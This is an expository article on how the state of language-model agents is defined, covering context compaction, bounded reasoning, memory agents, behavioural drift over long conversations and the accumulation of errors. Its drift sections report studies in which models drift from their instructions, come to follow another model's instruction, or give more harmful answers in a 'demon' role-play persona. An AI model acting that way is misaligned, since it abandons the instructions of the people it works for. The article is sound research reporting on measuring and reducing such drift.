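Language models often work as *agents*, meaning that a program carries out commands the model writes, such as searching the web, editing a file or running code, and adds the results to the context window. Those results depend on things outside the window, such as the contents of a file, so the window alone is no longer a state.

Deleting text from the window can remove information from the state. Many programs remove a model's reasoning before the user's next message and keep only its answers. Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. The model chooses 37 in its reasoning and replies "Ready". The visible conversation is not yet a state, because it doesn't include the number. If the program then deletes the reasoning and any cache entries computed from it, 37 no longer exists anywhere,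 and the answer to "Is it even?" can't depend on it. The shortened window is therefore a state. If the program keeps a copy of the reasoning and puts it back later, that copy is also part of the state.

### The agent's larger state

Between steps, the state of an agent has three parts:

$$X_t=(c_t,\,m_t,\,e_t).$$

The context $c_t$ is the text the model will read next. The stored memory $m_t$ contains saved notes and the program's records, such as how many steps the agent has left. The environment $e_t$ is everything else that can affect the result of a command, including websites, shared files and the people involved. Nobody can write down the whole environment, so a modeller includes only the parts the task involves. The line between memory and environment is partly a matter of convention. A notes file that only the agent can change is memory, but if others can edit it between the agent's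 readings, it behaves like part of the environment.

This invented episode shows how the three parts change. A user wants 40 chairs by 1 June for at most €2,000. Alder sells them for €48 each and delivers on 28 May, while Birch charges €45 and delivers on 9 June.

| Step | What it reads | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user states the request | the user's wishes (environment) | context |
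| 2. The model writes a search command | context | context |
| 3. The search returns both offers | the command and the environment | context |
| 4. The model saves both offers in a notes file | context | context and memory |
| 5. The program replaces the conversation with a summary that omits the deadline | context | context |
| 6. The model reopens its notes | context and memory | context |
| 7. The model orders from Birch, the cheaper shop | context and the environment | context and environment |

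The context and notes explain the choice at step 7, since nothing in either favours Alder. The deadline now exists only in the environment, because the user remembers it and will complain on 2 June. Later events in the run therefore depend on a past that the model can no longer see. A price change between steps 3 and 7 would also alter only the environment, and the model might not discover it until it placed the order.

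### Pakniyat's hybrid model

A *hybrid system* follows one rule most of the time and jumps when it reaches certain states. A bouncing ball is a standard example. Its height and velocity change smoothly in flight, but when the height reaches zero, the velocity jumps from downwards to upwards.

Pakniyat describes agents in this way, with two modes. In generation mode, the model adds one token at a time. When the context ends in a tool call, which corresponds to the ball reaching the ground, the system switches to tool mode and generation stops. The tool returns an observation y, and the context jumps to

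$$s^+=\Pi_K\big(\Phi(s,\mathrm{enc}(y))\big).$$

Here enc turns the observation into tokens, Φ inserts them into the context s, and $\Pi_K$ again keeps the last K tokens. The model then resumes writing. Pakniyat counts these switches between writing and tool calls on a third clock, separate from the clocks for layers and generation steps. Each token takes about the same time to generate, but the start and length of the next tool call are not known in advance.

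The formula gives the new context once y is known, but predicting y also requires the state of the environment. Pakniyat's diagram shows this dependence, though the paper gives no rule for how the environment changes and leaves a detailed treatment of agents to future work. Its proof that the window forms a Markov chain covers only uninterrupted generation. A complete model of the chair order would have to include the notes file, the shops' stock and the effect of each command on them. Modelling an agent that keeps writing while a long calculation runs in the background would also require a mode in which both happen at once.

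### Summarising as a choice of state

Step 5 of the episode is also a jump, but one that removes text. Developers call it *context compaction*. In the version that Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, write out, the program waits until the context h exceeds a fixed length and asks the model for a summary m. The agent then continues from

$$\tilde h_t=(I,\,m_t,\,a_{t-k},o_{t-k},\ldots,a_{t-1},o_{t-1}),$$

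where I is the task instruction, and the last k actions a and observations o stay word for word. At the next compaction, the model summarises a context that already contains the first summary. A detail lost the first time can come back only through the latest exact steps, the stored memory or the environment.

When an agent continues from such a summary, its new context, memory and environment together form a complete state for predicting what it does next, whatever the summary leaves out. The new context may still be a poor substitute for the old one for predicting what the agent would have done without the compaction. In the chair episode, one can correctly predict from the summary that the agent orders from Birch, but with the full conversation it would have ordered from Alder.

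Jiang and colleagues measure the second kind of failure. They let the agent continue from the summary, give the same continuation to a copy with the old context, and compare the two sets of next-token probabilities at every token the agent writes. The measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

which is zero only when p and q are the same. Here p comes from the summary and q from the old context. The procedure resembles the re-encoding test, with a summary in place of the original text. It can miss differences that would appear only on a path the agent didn't take.

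They also use the measure for training. A summary earns a higher reward the less it changes the agent's behaviour, and the agent learns to act after a compaction as it would have with the old context. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with a context limit of 32,000 tokens and up to three compactions per task. Compared with training on task success alone, the method raised the score by 4.6 percentage points on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching through documents, and by 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair tasks. The advantage was clearer with a limit of 16,000 tokens, where the agent had to summarise more often.

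The choice of summariser alone can make a large difference to how many tasks a model solves. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) used GLM-4.7-Flash for the programming and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 49.0 per cent with the worst of three summarisers and 55.5 per cent with the best. They explain that a summary can ruin the work that follows if it omits a file path, an error message or a command that has already failed. When they trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to do both the programming and the summarising, it solved 66.4 per cent of the tasks, 6.6 points more than before training. Its context held 80,000 tokens, but with three compactions a task could use up to four times as many.

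### Reasoning with a bounded state

A long chain of reasoning raises the same problem even without tools. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Markovian Thinker* that the state in ordinary reasoning is the whole text so far, which grows with every token. Their method, Delethink, limits the size of the state. The model first reasons for up to 8,000 tokens. Then the program deletes everything except the question, the first hundred or so tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000, and the model continues. Each later round can add 4,000 new tokens, so five rounds allow up to 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning.

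The program also clears the cache at each boundary and re-encodes the text it keeps, so no trace of the deleted reasoning can survive in old keys and values, whereas it can with sliding-window attention. At a boundary, the state is therefore the short text and the number of rounds left. Within a round, the text grows as usual.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in this way. It matched or outperformed the same model trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. With a limit of 96,000 tokens, it solved 49 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems and used 36,000 tokens on average. Because the context stays bounded, the computation needed for attention grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning instead of its square. For reasoning that averages about 95,000 tokens, they estimate that training takes 7 months on one H100 chip, compared with 27 months for the ordinary method.

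Larger models could work this way without special training. With contexts of 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B kept most or all of their usual accuracy on mathematics and science questions. This suggests that the recent part of a model's reasoning often contains enough to continue from, perhaps because models restate intermediate results as they go. To find a task where this fails, the researchers used crosswords, where the model loses a word it solved early unless it copies that word into the text that is kept. Delethink remained competitive on crosswords, but its limits showed.

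Other methods have the model rewrite its memory instead of keeping the latest text. The model in *MemAgent* (2025) reads a long document in pieces, updates a short written memory after each one, and then answers a question from the memory alone. The score of a 14-billion-parameter version fell only from about 80 to 71 as the documents got longer. But the model knows the question before it starts reading, so its memory needs to be sufficient only for that question. *Realize What Matters* (2026) adds that the model reads the document once and can't go back if an early passage turns out to be important.

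*MEM1* (2025) applies the idea to agents that rewrite a single block of notes and reasoning at every turn and discard the results of earlier commands. *MemTrain* (2026) trains memories on a broader task, recovering hidden words and earlier passages. Such a memory may be useful for more than one question, but it uses some of its limited space on details that no later question will need.

### Drift when nothing has been lost

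Behaviour can also change over a long conversation while the original instructions are still in the context window. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as always replying in French. At every round, they replaced the latest message with a test question in a duplicate of the conversation and used a program to score the reply. Across 200 conversations, the tested model followed its own instruction less as the rounds went on and began to follow the other model's instruction.

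The variable in that study is the score on one test question. It omits the rest of the conversation, including the other copy's messages, which probably helped cause the change. In a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, an attention head attended less to the instruction after each change of speaker, but its attention to the instruction stayed roughly constant within each reply. This pattern fits the idea that fading attention causes the drift, although the two could occur together for another reason.

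In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in activations. They recorded the activations of three models answering as themselves and playing 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the normal assistant minus the average for the roles, then tracked each reply's position along it in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the normal assistant when the topic was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

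Lu and colleagues conclude that the position of a model's reply depends more on the latest user message than on the model's previous position. An embedding of the latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the reply's position, but only 10 per cent of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. The low figure for movement doesn't establish their conclusion, because movement also depends on the previous message, which the regression left out. Adding the previous position to the regression and checking whether the prediction improves would be a more direct test.

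The position on the axis is not a state in any case. The directions that distinguish the roles, of which this axis is roughly the main one, explain only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in the models' activations during ordinary chats. In another experiment, the models played a role and then received a harmful request. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the normal assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Distance from the assistant still predicts risk to some extent. Keeping the activations within the normal range reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in a test with role-playing prompts.

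### Does drift settle at an equilibrium?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift stabilises instead of growing without limit. Their variable $D_t$ is the KL divergence at turn t between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which they use as a reference for behaviour that fits the user's goal. In an eight-turn task, the models repeatedly rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user pushed for a more informal style. In a second test, models played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated without rising steadily, and reminders of the goal reduced it by 6 to 12 per cent in the second test.

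To show that something pulls the divergence back, Dongre and colleagues fitted the rule

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t+\text{noise}$$

to the rewriting task. If b is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and the equilibrium is −a/b. But b is also negative if there is no pull at all. Suppose every turn's divergence is an independent random draw with average μ. Then

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=\mu-D_t+\text{noise},$$

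so b is −1 and the "equilibrium" is just the average. Four of their six estimates of b lie between −0.96 and −1.25, close to this value. The lowest, −2.44, would mean that each deviation from the equilibrium is followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the divergence would swing ever more widely. Eight turns are too few to estimate b reliably. The data show no runaway growth over that period, but they don't show that an equilibrium exists.

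The model could also be drifting even if $D_t$ stayed constant. GPT-4.1, the reference model, reads the same growing conversation, so both models could move away from the user's goal while the distance between them stays the same. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that another reference model could give different results. They also had a judge model score each reply against the original goal, which helps detect drift that both models share.

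*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer runs, using 57 real sessions in which people worked with agents, mostly on software. At many points, the researchers copied the context, added an unrelated question to the copy, such as which programming language the model likes best, and discarded the copy after the model answered. A judge model rated how much each answer sounded like a standard assistant, from 0 to 3. For comparison, the researchers asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length.

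For one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real text than after the meaningless text. Across all the sessions, the difference was present at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards. The 169 compactions in the sessions hardly changed it. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the cause seems to be the kind of text in the window rather than a slow build-up over the session. This pattern differs from the gradual decline of 2024, but the models, conversations and measured variable also differ.

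The size of the effect depends on which model judges it. With five judge models, the average difference was positive for some and negative for others, although the judges broadly agreed on which models drifted more. In an extension from September 2026, the primary judge's ratings showed a large shift in Opus 5, almost none in GPT-6 and an intermediate one in Fable 5.1. The rating also covers only the tone of the answers, not the files, tools and unfinished work that determine whether an agent will complete its task. The accumulated text can help with those. Three models chose the details of their next command more accurately when the context came from the same task.

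### How errors accumulate

Drift concerns gradual changes, but a single wrong step can also spoil a long task. Pakniyat considers a series of claims that someone can check, such as the lines of a calculation. Suppose that as long as all claims so far are correct, the next one is wrong with probability at least α. The chance of continuing without an error is then at most 1 − α each time, and multiplying these chances gives

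$$P(\text{the first }M\text{ claims are all correct})\le(1-\alpha)^M.$$

For α = 0.01 and M = 100, the limit is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. The errors need not be independent, because the assumption already takes the earlier claims into account. Pakniyat doesn't estimate α for any real model.

The formula limits the chance of a flawless record, which can be much lower than the chance of a correct final answer. Suppose a model revises one answer 100 times. Each revision has a 1 per cent chance of spoiling a correct answer and a 20 per cent chance of repairing a wrong one. In the long run, the share x of correct answers satisfies

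$$0.01x=0.2(1-x),$$

so x is about 0.95. The final answer is right 95 per cent of the time, although only 37 per cent of runs are flawless. Some errors can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If α is the risk of such an error at each step, the formula does limit final success, because the damage is in the environment and no later text can undo it.

Real sessions are long enough for this difference to matter. One session that Ding and colleagues studied had 9,643 agent steps. Even if only one step in 1,000 went wrong, the chance of completing a session of that length without an error would be about 1 in 15,000. Agents that work for this long must therefore be able to recover from errors, by themselves or with the user's help.

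Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the risk of an error stays constant from turn to turn. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B almost never failed at the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, the error-free share would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

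To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a history without errors, but they also got worse when it contained errors. The paper calls this *self-conditioning*. It resembles the self-reinforcement behind repetition loops, since in both cases the model continues a pattern in its own text.

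Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it doesn't affect Pakniyat's limit on flawless runs. But it makes recovery harder, so the calculation with a fixed 20 per cent chance of repair would be too optimistic. The state also needs to include at least the share of errors in the visible history, because whether the latest answer is correct is no longer enough to predict the next error.

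Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not become less accurate, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers, and the program had deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. Removing old turns from the context also helped models that answered directly. This task requires only the list, the latest total and the new word, so the rest of the history could only mislead the model.
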